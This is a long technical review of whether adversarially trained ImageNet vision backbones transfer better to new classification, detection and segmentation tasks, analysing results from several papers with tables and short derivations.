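| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 → 58.80 | +2.78 | 63.90 → 64.97 | +1.07 | 0.01 |

With fixed features, the robust model is more accurate on all 12 datasets, by 5.2 points on average. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the average gain on the other ten is 2.7 points. The two models are nearly equal on DTD, Flowers and Pets.

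With full-network transfer, the robust model's average lead is only 0.75 percentage points, or 0.5 without the CIFAR datasets. The lead is statistically significant on eight datasets, but there is no clear difference on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises by only about one point, from 97.72% to 98.70%, but this removes 43% of the errors.

Retraining the whole network affects accuracy more than the choice of backbone. A standard backbone with full-network transfer beats a robust backbone with fixed features on every dataset, by 42 points on Aircraft and 40 on Cars.

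The ties on Aircraft and Cars are unsurprising, since the starting weights hardly matter on those datasets. When Kornblith and colleagues trained Inception v4 on Cars, it reached 93.3% accuracy from ImageNet weights and 92.7% from random ones. On Aircraft, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%, respectively.

### How robust are the winning models?

Outside CIFAR, the best models with fixed features are barely robust. Nine of the ten were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 or less, and the tenth with 0.25. An attacker who spreads a budget of 0.05 evenly over the image can shift each pixel value by only about 0.03/255. The attack that RobustBench uses for ImageNet can shift every value by 4/255, a change more than 100 times as large in ℓ2 norm.

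These models also lose almost no ImageNet accuracy, so their results hardly conflict with the expectation that more accurate models transfer better. The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do conflict with it, since the best budget with fixed features there is 3. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the details separating a dataset's categories are.

### The role of one very wide network

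In the full grid, the best robust model with fixed features is the ×4 WideResNet-50 on all 12 datasets, while the best standard model is a smaller network on ten of them. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the ×4 network's results, which are odd.

With fixed features, switching from standard training to adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raises the ×4 network's accuracy from 65.04% to 69.26% on Food, from 55.92% to 58.75% on SUN397 and from 57.68% to 72.88% on CIFAR-100. The other three networks become less accurate on Food after the same switch, and their accuracy on SUN397 changes by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. These differences appear even though an attacker who spreads this budget evenly across the image can shift each pixel value by less than 0.01/255.

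To see how much depends on this network, one can fix the budget at 0.05, near the middle of the winning values, and average the change from standard training over the ten datasets other than CIFAR:

| Network | Fixed features | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.1 points | −0.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | +0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| WideResNet-50 ×2 | −0.7 points | 0.0 points |
| WideResNet-50 ×4 | +3.4 points | +0.5 points |

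Only the ×4 network gains much from robust training. With fixed features on these ten datasets, the best robust models beat the best standard models by more than 2.5 points on average, but by only 0.8 points when the ×4 network is excluded.

Salman and colleagues attribute these results to a general effect of width, in which the transfer accuracy of standard models levels off or falls as networks get wider, while that of robust models keeps rising. They may be right, but their standard ×4 checkpoint may instead transfer unusually badly for some reason unrelated to robustness. Training a second standard ×4 network from a different random seed would help settle the question.

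### Choosing the best of many models

Picking the best of nine values of ε favours the robust models even if robustness does nothing, because the best of nine results tends to beat a single result by luck. Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing ε with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another, so a model chosen because of a lucky training run on the new task would lose that advantage.

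The new seeds do not guard against luck in the ImageNet training, because they change only the training on the downstream task, and all ten runs start from the same ImageNet weights. A network that happened to learn unusually useful features would do well in both the search and the final test. The t-test has the same limitation because it shows that one set of weights transfers better than another, but not that a newly trained pair would differ in the same way.

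Suppose robustness makes no difference, but luck in ImageNet training gives transfer accuracy a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of nine robust versions would then beat the one standard version by about 0.45 points on average, close to the average lead of 0.5 points with full-network transfer outside CIFAR. The true amount of luck is unknown, so this lead may still be real, but it is small enough for choosing the best of nine versions to matter. That selection cannot plausibly explain the 14- and 21-point leads on the CIFAR datasets with fixed features.

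### Results at ε = 3

Someone who needs a backbone with substantial robustness cannot choose a budget of 0.01. Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures at an ℓ2 budget of 3 and used full-network transfer on seven datasets. This comparison involves no choice among budgets. The most accurate of the six, DenseNet-161, gave these results:

| Dataset | Standard | Robust, ε = 3 | Difference |
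|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.84% | 98.67% | +0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.53% | 88.65% | +2.12 |
| Caltech-101 | 94.78% | 93.84% | −0.94 |
| Caltech-256 | 86.22% | 84.35% | −1.87 |
| Cars | 91.28% | 90.91% | −0.37 |
| Flowers | 97.93% | 95.77% | −2.16 |
| Pets | 94.55% | 91.85% | −2.70 |

The other five architectures show almost the same pattern. Across all six, the robust version is more accurate in all 12 comparisons on the CIFAR datasets and less accurate in 29 of the 30 on the other five datasets. The exception is MobileNet-v2 on Caltech-101, where the robust version leads by 0.11 points. The robust version can trail by much more in small networks than in DenseNet-161. On Pets, the robust ShuffleNet is 7.7 points behind its standard version, and the robust MNASNet is 17.8 points behind.

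Freezing the backbone can make the accuracy losses larger. With fixed features, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 is less accurate than the standard one by 11.3 points on Birdsnap and 8.4 points on Pets, although it is two points more accurate on Aircraft.

Among backbones trained with the same perturbation budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still tend to transfer better. Across the six architectures at ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy explains 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for the standard versions. However, six networks is a small sample, and the share is lower on some other datasets (72% on Pets and 38% on Flowers, where MNASNet did extremely badly). Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer, but that adversarial training increases robustness at the expense of ImageNet accuracy.

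Most leaderboard models have an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but Salman and colleagues report transfer results for ℓ∞ models only on the CIFAR datasets. With full-network transfer, a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 raised accuracy from 97.14% to 97.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.75% to 86.90% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR datasets are also where the ℓ2 models did best, so these results are weak evidence of how ℓ∞ models would do on photographs of birds or pets.

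### Few labelled images and short training

A better starting point should matter most when the new task has little training data. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* with the four ResNet-50 models from the MadryLab library, one standard and three robust. They retrained the last three convolutional blocks (nine layers) and the output layer and froze the rest, a setup between fixed-feature and full-network transfer. Retraining three blocks gave the best results overall.

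They used random subsets of six datasets, starting at 100 images, and averaged over 5 to 20 runs for each subset size. The full datasets got one run each. Their most successful robust model had an ℓ2 budget of 3 and, by their count, an ImageNet accuracy of 57.90%, against 76.13% for the standard model. Each cell again gives the standard model first:

| New task | 100 images | 800 images | 3,200 images | 25,600 images | All images |
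|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 → 51.9 | 74.2 → 78.7 | 83.8 → 87.6 | 93.9 → 94.9 | 95.4 → 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 27.6 → 33.7 | 51.5 → 56.9 | 75.1 → 75.7 | 78.5 → 79.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 71.2 | 74.3 → 85.6 | 92.2 → 94.4 | 95.3 → 96.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 66.1 → 71.8 | 82.7 → 85.2 | 88.0 → 89.4 | 93.4 → 93.2 | 94.5 → 94.7 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 34.3 → 51.8 | 63.0 → 79.7 | 81.4 → 89.7 | 97.0 → 97.5 | 98.1 → 98.4 |
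| MNIST (digits) | 68.7 → 83.8 | 91.8 → 96.1 | 96.4 → 98.1 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 99.2 → 99.4 |

The robust model's average lead over the standard model is more than nine points with 100 or 800 images, 5.3 with 3,200, and 0.4 with the full datasets. The largest single lead is on SVHN with 400 images, where the robust model reaches 62.0% and the standard one 37.3%. On CIFAR-10, the robust model with 1,600 images matches the accuracy of the standard model with 3,200.

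The robust backbone also learns faster. With 3,200 images, it was already ahead on all six datasets after 11 and 21 epochs of a 150-epoch run. This is useful to anyone limited to a short training run, since an epoch of fine-tuning takes the same computation for both backbones.

A pretrained backbone is less useful when the new task has plenty of labels. With all the training images, a ResNet-50 trained entirely from random weights beat the robust backbone on SVHN, KMNIST and MNIST, and was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. (All its layers were free to adapt, whereas most of the robust backbone's were frozen.)

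A larger budget can remove the benefit even on CIFAR. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fell behind the standard model on CIFAR-100 with 3,200 or more images, and on CIFAR-10 with 12,800 or more. With all the CIFAR-100 images, it was 2.4 points behind. But Salman and colleagues' own 8/255 ResNet-50 beat its standard counterpart on CIFAR-100 by 1.5 points with full-network transfer, so the result depends on how much of the network one retrains or on the particular weights.

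Utrera and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by another group, in which a robust ImageNet model with an ℓ∞ budget of 5 (on the 0–255 scale) was less accurate than a standard one on both CIFAR datasets. They note that their own best model used an ℓ2 budget. But the norm is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since their ℓ∞ model at 4/255 was more accurate than the standard one on both full CIFAR datasets.

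All six datasets have low-resolution images, which Utrera and colleagues enlarged for the network, so their results do not establish that robust backbones help with small sets of ordinary photographs. The 12-dataset comparison suggests that having few training images is not enough for a robust backbone to help. Flowers has only 2,040 training images and Pets 3,680, and neither shows a gain with full-network transfer.

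### Later tests

*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) challenges the 2020 papers most directly, arguing that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. It attributes the benefit of adversarial training to regularisation, which restricts the features a network can learn, and argues that other restrictions can help too.

Xu and colleagues tested whether more robust backbones transfer better by transferring ImageNet networks, mainly a ResNet-18, to CIFAR-10 with fixed features. They chose CIFAR-10 because Salman and colleagues had found the strongest link between robustness and transfer there. Several changes to the ImageNet training improved the transfer score but made the network less robust, including stronger weight decay on the backbone and blurring the training images or reducing their resolution. When they varied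 the size of the last layer's weights, robustness and the transfer score had a correlation of about −0.9.

The transfer score, however, is not accuracy on the new task. It is

(new-task accuracy − ImageNet accuracy) of the tested model − (new-task accuracy − ImageNet accuracy) of the standard model

so a model can improve its score just by getting worse on ImageNet. Take the robust ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues at ε = 3, with fixed features on Pets. It reaches 82.54% on Pets and 62.83% on ImageNet, and the standard model reaches 90.92% and 75.80%. The robust model's score is 19.71 − 15.12, or +4.59, even though it is 8.4 points less accurate on Pets.

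The negative correlations therefore do not show that less robust backbones give higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues do report that simple regularisation sometimes gave higher accuracy on the new task than either standard or adversarial training. This supports their view that robustness isn't necessary, and it suggests that training changes that need less compute than adversarial training may also be worth trying for someone who cares only about clean accuracy.

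*HybridAugment++* (2023) trains a ResNet-50 by altering the frequency content of the training images, without using adversarial examples. After fine-tuning, this network beat a standard ResNet-50 on most of the classification datasets tested.

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that repeats the 12-dataset comparison with transformers, ConvNeXt or stronger standard baselines. This matters because both robust and standard models have improved since 2020. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a robust ConvNeXt-L loses about half as much ImageNet accuracy as the 2020 ResNet-50 did. That might help it on new tasks, but the old results don't show whether it would transfer better than a standard ConvNeXt-L.

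The search found no test of robust ImageNet backbones on medical images either. For satellite and aerial images, the nearest evidence is *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021), which studied segmentation and detection instead of classification. It found that adversarial robustness seemed unrelated to how well a model worked in a new geographical area.

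## Why do robust features help on some tasks and not others?

Image scale explains much of the difference. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, which lowers its accuracy on tasks whose categories differ only in small details, such as bird species or pet breeds. Enlarging a low-resolution image makes its details bigger, so the network misses fewer of them, but this doesn't fully explain why robust backbones do so well on CIFAR.

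### Class differences smaller than ε

Salman and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a task in which one pixel value is 0 in one class and d in the other, and all other values are 0. A linear classifier on a standard network's features should separate the classes perfectly, however small d is. But a robust network has learned to ignore changes with an ℓ2 length of up to ε, so if d is smaller than ε, its features should hardly differ between the two classes.

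Real robust networks are less constrained than this, because adversarial training keeps the loss low under attack without forcing every feature to stay constant. With frozen features, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 3 still reaches 86.5% on Flowers, so its features must keep a lot of fine detail.

The original size of the images matters because the network receives them at 224 × 224 pixels. Salman and colleagues point out that one pixel of a CIFAR image then fills several pixels, which moves the classes further apart. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, puts a number on this. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels turns each value into 7 × 7 = 49 copies. If two original images differ by a₁, a₂, … in their individual values, the enlarged images differ by

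√(49 · (a₁² + a₂² + …)) = 7 · √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

Enlargement therefore multiplies every ℓ2 distance by seven, so a budget of ε = 3 on the large image corresponds to 3/7, or about 0.43, on the original. For example, changing one colour value from 0 to 1 in a photograph that is already 224 pixels wide has a length of 1, well within a budget of 3. The same change in a CIFAR image has a length of 7 after enlargement, which exceeds the budget.

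The factor of 7 is approximate. Salman and colleagues enlarge test images to 256 × 256 and then crop them to the centre, so their factor is closer to 8. Image software also usually blends neighbouring pixels instead of repeating them, which reduces sharp differences.

This cannot be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, repeating pixels does not change the ℓ∞ size of a difference, yet ℓ∞ models also do very well on CIFAR. With fixed features, a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 raises accuracy from 78.16% to 93.35% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.57% to 77.17% on CIFAR-100. Second, the one-pixel task shows only how robustness can hurt, because the standard network is already perfect on it.

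### Shrinking all 12 datasets

To test the role of scale, Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged them again, and repeated the transfer experiments with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. These are the ResNet-50's results with fixed features. Each cell gives the standard model's accuracy first and that of the model trained at ε = 3 second:

| Dataset | Original images (%) | Difference | Shrunk images (%) | Difference |
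|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37.27 → 39.32 | +2.05 | 15.87 → 28.59 | +12.72 |
| Birdsnap | 48.35 → 37.10 | −11.25 | 13.85 → 22.98 | +9.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 → 94.77 | +15.16 | 79.63 → 94.81 | +15.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 → 79.43 | +21.49 | 58.01 → 79.50 | +21.49 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 → 87.43 | −1.52 | 56.55 → 78.86 | +22.31 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 → 75.42 | −6.79 | 42.73 → 59.79 | +17.06 |
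| Cars | 44.52 → 40.34 | −4.18 | 13.16 → 24.19 | +11.03 |
| DTD | 68.14 → 59.59 | −8.55 | 41.28 → 43.83 | +2.55 |
| Flowers | 91.28 → 86.49 | −4.79 | 66.65 → 78.31 | +11.66 |
| Food | 65.49 → 58.90 | −6.59 | 36.46 → 46.45 | +9.99 |
| Pets | 90.92 → 82.54 | −8.38 | 53.98 → 69.43 | +15.45 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 → 49.30 | −5.39 | 23.62 → 33.90 | +10.28 |

On the ten datasets other than CIFAR, shrinking the images moves the robust model from an average of 5.5 points behind to 12.2 points ahead. A budget of ε = 3 was best for the ResNet-50 on none of the ten datasets with the original images, but on seven with shrunk images. The effect is much smaller with full-network transfer, where the robust ResNet-50 leads by an average of 1.3 points on shrunk images and is slightly behind on four of the ten datasets.

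Salman and colleagues don't regard this evidence as conclusive. They have no direct measure of how fine-grained a dataset is, so they use resolution as a crude proxy.

Their caution is justified, because shrinking an image also destroys its fine detail. On Pets, the standard ResNet-50 loses 37 points when the images are shrunk, and the robust one loses 13. The robust network may do better on shrunk images simply because the standard one depends more on fine detail. This would also explain why ℓ∞ models do well on CIFAR. It fits Xu and colleagues' finding that blurring the ImageNet training images improved their transfer score on CIFAR-10, although that score also rises when ImageNet accuracy falls. One could test the idea by training a standard network on ImageNet images that have been shrunk and enlarged in the same way.

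On all ten datasets, the robust model with shrunk images is less accurate than the standard model with the original ones, so making a robust backbone look better is not a good reason to shrink photographs.

### ImageNet accuracy, width and texture

Robust models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, but the link is not generally tighter than it is for standard models. Across six architectures trained at ε = 3, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer accuracy better than it did for the standard versions on only three of the seven datasets tested (both CIFAR datasets and Caltech-256). Salman and colleagues' view that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer rests partly on the CIFAR-10 result.

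It is harder to show that robustness improves transfer between models of equal accuracy. A robust DenseNet-161 and a standard MobileNet-v2 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (66.1% and 65.3%). With full-network transfer, the robust DenseNet is better on six of the seven datasets, including by 8.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.8 on Caltech-256. But DenseNet is also the stronger architecture, since its standard version beats the standard MobileNet on all seven, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of robustness and architecture.

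Width is easier to study because the collection includes three networks that differ only in width. At ε = 3 with fixed features, doubling the ResNet-50's width raises accuracy on all 12 datasets, and so does doubling it again, for an average total gain of 2.1 points. For standard networks, the second doubling lowers accuracy on ten of the datasets. The odd standard ×4 checkpoint may explain part of that decline, but it doesn't affect the robust networks' gains.

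These gains may again be due simply to higher ImageNet accuracy. Quadrupling the width raises the robust network's ImageNet accuracy by 6.8 points and the standard network's by only 2.1. If higher accuracy improves transfer at a fixed ε, robust networks should gain more from width for that reason alone.

Salman and colleagues also tested whether insensitivity to texture helps transfer as much as adversarial robustness does. They compared robust networks with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of ImageNet photographs with those of paintings so that a network has to rely more on shape. The robust networks transferred better on every dataset considered, which suggests that insensitivity to texture is not enough to produce the benefit. However, stylising the images also changes the training data in other ways, so the difference in transfer may not be due only to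 the kind of insensitivity.

### Robust and non-robust features

The most influential explanation of why robust features might be better starts from the kinds of pattern a classifier can use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* treats a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

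average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and it is robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst allowed change:

average of [ minimum over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Standard training does not keep a model from relying on such features, because they lower the loss as well as any others.

The paper tests whether non-robust features exist in real images by building a training set that looks mislabelled. Take a photograph of a dog, choose another category such as "cat", and add a small adversarial change that makes a standard network answer "cat". Then store the altered photograph under the label "cat". To a person, it is still a dog. A new network learns from thousands of such images and takes its test on ordinary, correctly labelled ones:

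| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label set by a fixed rule for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the network could not learn to recognise real cats from them. The last row is the harder test because, under a fixed rule, the visible features of dogs consistently predict the wrong label, so any use of them lowers the test score.

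A simple model in the same paper shows how ε controls the reliance on such features. Two classes have normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. Training under an ℓ2 attack finds the correct means, but for budgets up to some limit it replaces the variance s in each direction with

s/2 + c + √(c·s + s²/4)

where c is 0 without an attack and grows with the budget. The classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose two directions have the same mean and variances of 1 and 0.01. Without an attack, the classifier gives the low-variance direction 100 times as much weight. At c = 0.25, the learned variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the ratio falls to 4.8. The robust classifier still uses the more precise direction, but relies on it far less.

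If this account is right, discarding fragile patterns should help transfer when those patterns are specific to ImageNet and hurt it when the new task needs them. The relabelling experiments can't show which case is more common, because training and testing used the same data set.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, recognisable parts of objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns. A network that relies less on these parts would have more trouble telling breeds and species apart, which may be why the ε = 3 models do worse on Pets and Birdsnap.

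### What robust features preserve

A gain in transfer also requires that the remaining features describe more than ImageNet's own categories. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by trying to recover images from their features. They began with one image, x₁, and altered it until its features matched those of a second image, x₂:

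minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where R(x) is the output of the next-to-last layer. With a standard ResNet-50, the result had almost the same features as x₂ but still looked like x₁. With a robust ResNet-50, it looked like x₂. The robust network's features could not be matched closely without a change to x₁ much larger than the ε used in training.

The method also worked for images from categories absent from the training data, and even for structured random patterns. This result is the most relevant to transfer because it suggests that robust features describe images in general. But the recovered images match their targets only in broad content, so they could lose the markings that separate two similar birds and still look right to a person.

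Engstrom and colleagues see adversarial training as a way to make a network ignore very small changes to an image, as people do. A network trained this way should learn features closer to those that people use.

A rival explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), starts from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Overlapping features usually interfere with one another only slightly, but an attacker can combine many small effects into a large one. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, adversarial training reduced the overlap.

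For real networks, they trained sparse autoencoders on Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18s with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time, worked better on the more robust networks. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet measure overlap in a real network or change it to see what happens.

If robust networks do store fewer features, widening them would make room for more. This would fit the steady gains from width, although Gorton and Lewis did not test transfer.

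The two explanations may each cover some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit predictive patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful more broadly, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

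### Do robust networks agree with each other, or with people?

If adversarial training leads networks towards a common set of general features, robust networks should resemble one another. Jones and colleagues made this claim in 2022. Klabunde and colleagues tested it with seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet-1K, at ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 3, and with other networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They compared the networks' predictions and used four similarity measures to compare their next-to-last layers.

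On ImageNet-1K, the features became more similar by all four measures as ε rose. Predictions on ordinary images did not become more similar, and pairs of robust networks agreed less often than pairs of standard ones. Lower accuracy tends to reduce agreement, but Klabunde and colleagues calculated that accuracy alone did not require agreement to be this low. On the other two data sets, the link between ε and the similarity of features on ordinary images was significant for only one of the four measures.

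They traced the disagreement to the last layer. When they replaced it with a new linear layer and trained that layer for 30 epochs at ε = 3, most pairs of networks agreed more than before, and more than standard networks did. The exceptions all included the ResNet-18.

This is encouraging for fixed-feature transfer, because the user replaces the part of the network that differs most. But similar features are not necessarily better, and the convergence was clear only for networks trained on the full ImageNet-1K.

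The evidence is weaker for the idea that robust features are close to human ones. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

The four networks used to make the pictures matched a person's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other nine viewers matched it 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched their choice in only 45.3–54.5% of cases.

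The average is about 50% partly because of the design. The two networks give opposite answers on every picture, so whenever one agrees with a person, the other does not. None of the four did clearly better than the others, which is more informative than the average. Reznik and colleagues estimated by simulation that a network matching human judgement would have scored 85.5–87.9%.

Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer estimate of ordinary agreement. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these networks, agreement with people was not significantly related to robust accuracy, clean accuracy or size.

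The study included no standard networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people mostly agreed with the robust network when it disagreed with a non-robust one. So robust features may be more human-like than standard ones but still far from human. All the networks in the study were ℓ∞ models at 4/255, whereas Engstrom and colleagues studied ℓ2 models.

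### A mathematical model in which adversarial training helps

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that adversarial training can improve transfer in a simplified setting. The learner has many source tasks, each with two classes, and the data in task t follow

x = y · μₜ + noise

where y is +1 or −1. The vectors μₜ differ between tasks but all lie in one small subspace, which the target task shares. The learner fits a linear classifier to each source task and combines the classifiers to estimate the subspace. It then freezes that estimate and trains only a small classifier on the target data, as in fixed-feature transfer.

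ℓ2 adversarial training helps when some source tasks have much stronger signals, relative to the noise, than others. When all the signals are equally strong relative to the noise, adversarial training doesn't help, because standard training already estimates the subspace about as well as any method can.

The reason follows from the loss that Deng and colleagues use. For a linear classifier β with a length of at most 1, and an estimated class mean m, the average loss under the worst ℓ2 attack is

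−β·m + ε‖β‖

The best β points in the same direction as m, which makes the loss −‖β‖(‖m‖ − ε). The best length for β is therefore its maximum of 1 if m is longer than ε, and 0 if m is shorter. With ε = 1, a task whose mean has length 3 counts fully towards the estimate of the subspace, and one whose mean has length 0.5 contributes nothing. Standard training gives both tasks equal weight, even though the direction of the shorter mean may be mostly noise.

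ImageNet training is quite different, with one task of 1,000 categories and a deep nonlinear network. Deng and colleagues confirm that adversarial training on ImageNet improves fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10, whether it uses all the ImageNet images or a tenth of them. But their theoretical model assumes that the target task needs only the subspace that the source tasks share, so it doesn't cover tasks like Birdsnap, which depend on details that a robust network has learned to ignore.

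## Do robust backbones help object detection and segmentation?

A robust backbone makes a detector or segmenter considerably harder to attack, at least when the detector or segmenter is also trained on adversarial examples. The benefit on ordinary images is less certain. In a 2020 study, the best robust backbones led to better detectors than a standard one, but a different set of standard weights did just as well on one of the three tasks. More robust backbones lose a smaller share of their performance on noisy or blurred images, but they also start from lower performance on ordinary images.

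### How detectors and segmenters work, and how to score them

A classifier needs only one list of features for the whole image. A detector also has to locate objects, so it uses the grids of features that the backbone's layers produce, often at several resolutions. Many detectors merge these grids with a feature pyramid network, which passes information from the coarse grids to the fine ones. Faster R-CNN, the detector in most of the experiments below, first proposes boxes that might contain an object, then classifies the object in each box and adjusts the box's edges. Mask R-CNN also outlines each object, a task called instance segmentation.

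Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category but does not separate two neighbouring objects of the same kind. A segmenter's decoder, such as UPerNet or PSPNet, turns the backbone's grids into a full-sized map of categories. In both detectors and segmenters, the backbone usually starts with ImageNet weights and the added parts start with random ones.

The scores for both tasks rely on intersection over union:

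IoU = area shared by the prediction and the truth / area covered by either

If a predicted box and a true box are both 100 × 100 pixels and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. The IoU is 8,000/12,000, or about 0.67.

A detection is correct if it has the right category and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold. To compute average precision (AP), one ranks a category's detections by the model's confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over categories. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The COCO data set's stricter AP averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the box in the example would pass four of them.

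For semantic segmentation, one counts pixels over the whole test set. The IoU of a category is

true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives)

and mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over categories. It penalises a model that ignores rare categories. If 90% of all pixels are road and 10% are pedestrian, a model that answers "road" everywhere has a pixel accuracy of 90% but an mIoU of only 45%.

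The main data sets are PASCAL VOC (20 object categories), COCO (80 categories and about 118,000 training images), and ADE20K (a segmentation data set with 150 categories).

### Clean performance

Salman and colleagues tested ResNet-50 backbones in the detection library Detectron2, using its default settings. They trained object detectors on VOC and COCO, and instance segmentation models on COCO. In all three cases, starting from the best robust backbone gave a higher AP than starting from the standard one. They also report that robust backbones generally did better, so the result does not depend entirely on a single backbone.

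As in the classification study, picking the best of several budgets favoured the robust models. On VOC, Salman and colleagues compared twelve robust backbones with one standard backbone. On COCO, they first tried every ε with a short training schedule. They then trained the three robust backbones with the highest box AP, along with the standard backbone, for three times as long, and averaged four runs.

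The standard baseline was also at a disadvantage because Detectron2's settings were tuned for the original ResNet weights, while Salman and colleagues used weights from torchvision, whose ResNet-50 is slightly different. According to a note in Detectron2's code, torchvision models perform worse there. The best robust backbones still beat the published results for the original weights on VOC detection and COCO instance segmentation, but fell 0.07 points of box AP short on COCO detection.

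The robust networks also use the torchvision design, so comparing them with torchvision's standard weights is a reasonable test of adversarial training. The comparison is less useful to someone choosing a backbone, who can download the original weights instead. On COCO detection, the robust models perform about the same as those original weights, so they offer no measurable gain. But they were trained for detection with settings tuned for another network, and might do better with settings of their own.

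### Noise, blur and weather

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, fine-tuned the robust ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had released, at ℓ2 budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. They trained all the weights on ordinary images of COCO (with Mask R-CNN) and ADE20K (with UPerNet), then tested the models on the 15 types of corruption from ImageNet-C. Their main measure is the relative drop:

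drop = 1 − (average score on corrupted images / score on clean images)

Models initialized from more robust backbones had lower clean scores but smaller relative drops on corrupted images. The ε = 0.1 backbone gave the largest drop on both data sets. On ImageNet itself, the order of the drops was reversed, and the ε = 0.1 model had both the highest clean accuracy and the smallest drop.

Yamada and Otani conclude from this reversal that adversarial training of the backbone does not help robustness transfer. They expect transferable robustness to produce a similar pattern on ImageNet-C and on the new tasks, but the model that is most robust to corrupted ImageNet images is the least robust after fine-tuning.

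That conclusion doesn't follow from their results. The reversal makes ImageNet-C a poor guide to how these backbones behave in a detector, but adversarial training could still be useful there. All four models in the comparison are adversarially trained, so the closest thing to a standard starting point is the ε = 0.1 model, whose ImageNet accuracy is only a point below that of the standard ResNet-50. Compared with that model, the more adversarially robust models, trained with larger budgets, kept a larger share of their performance.

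A smaller relative drop can still mean worse performance on corrupted images, because

score on corrupted images = clean score × (1 − drop)

Suppose a larger ε lowers clean AP from 40 to 36. If the model trained with the smaller ε keeps 60% of its AP on corrupted images, it scores 24 on them, so the model trained with the larger ε has to keep more than 66.7% of its AP to score higher.

Another experiment by Yamada and Otani shows that this is a real concern. They started from a backbone trained with PRIME, an augmentation method, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that also used PRIME:

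| Task | Fine-tuning | Clean score | Corrupted score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detection (AP) | Ordinary | 36.42 | 28.30 | 22.29% |
| COCO detection (AP) | With PRIME | 31.47 | 24.80 | 21.21% |
| ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | Ordinary | 40.64 | 28.56 | 29.73% |
| ADE20K segmentation (mIoU) | With PRIME | 40.91 | 30.56 | 25.31% |

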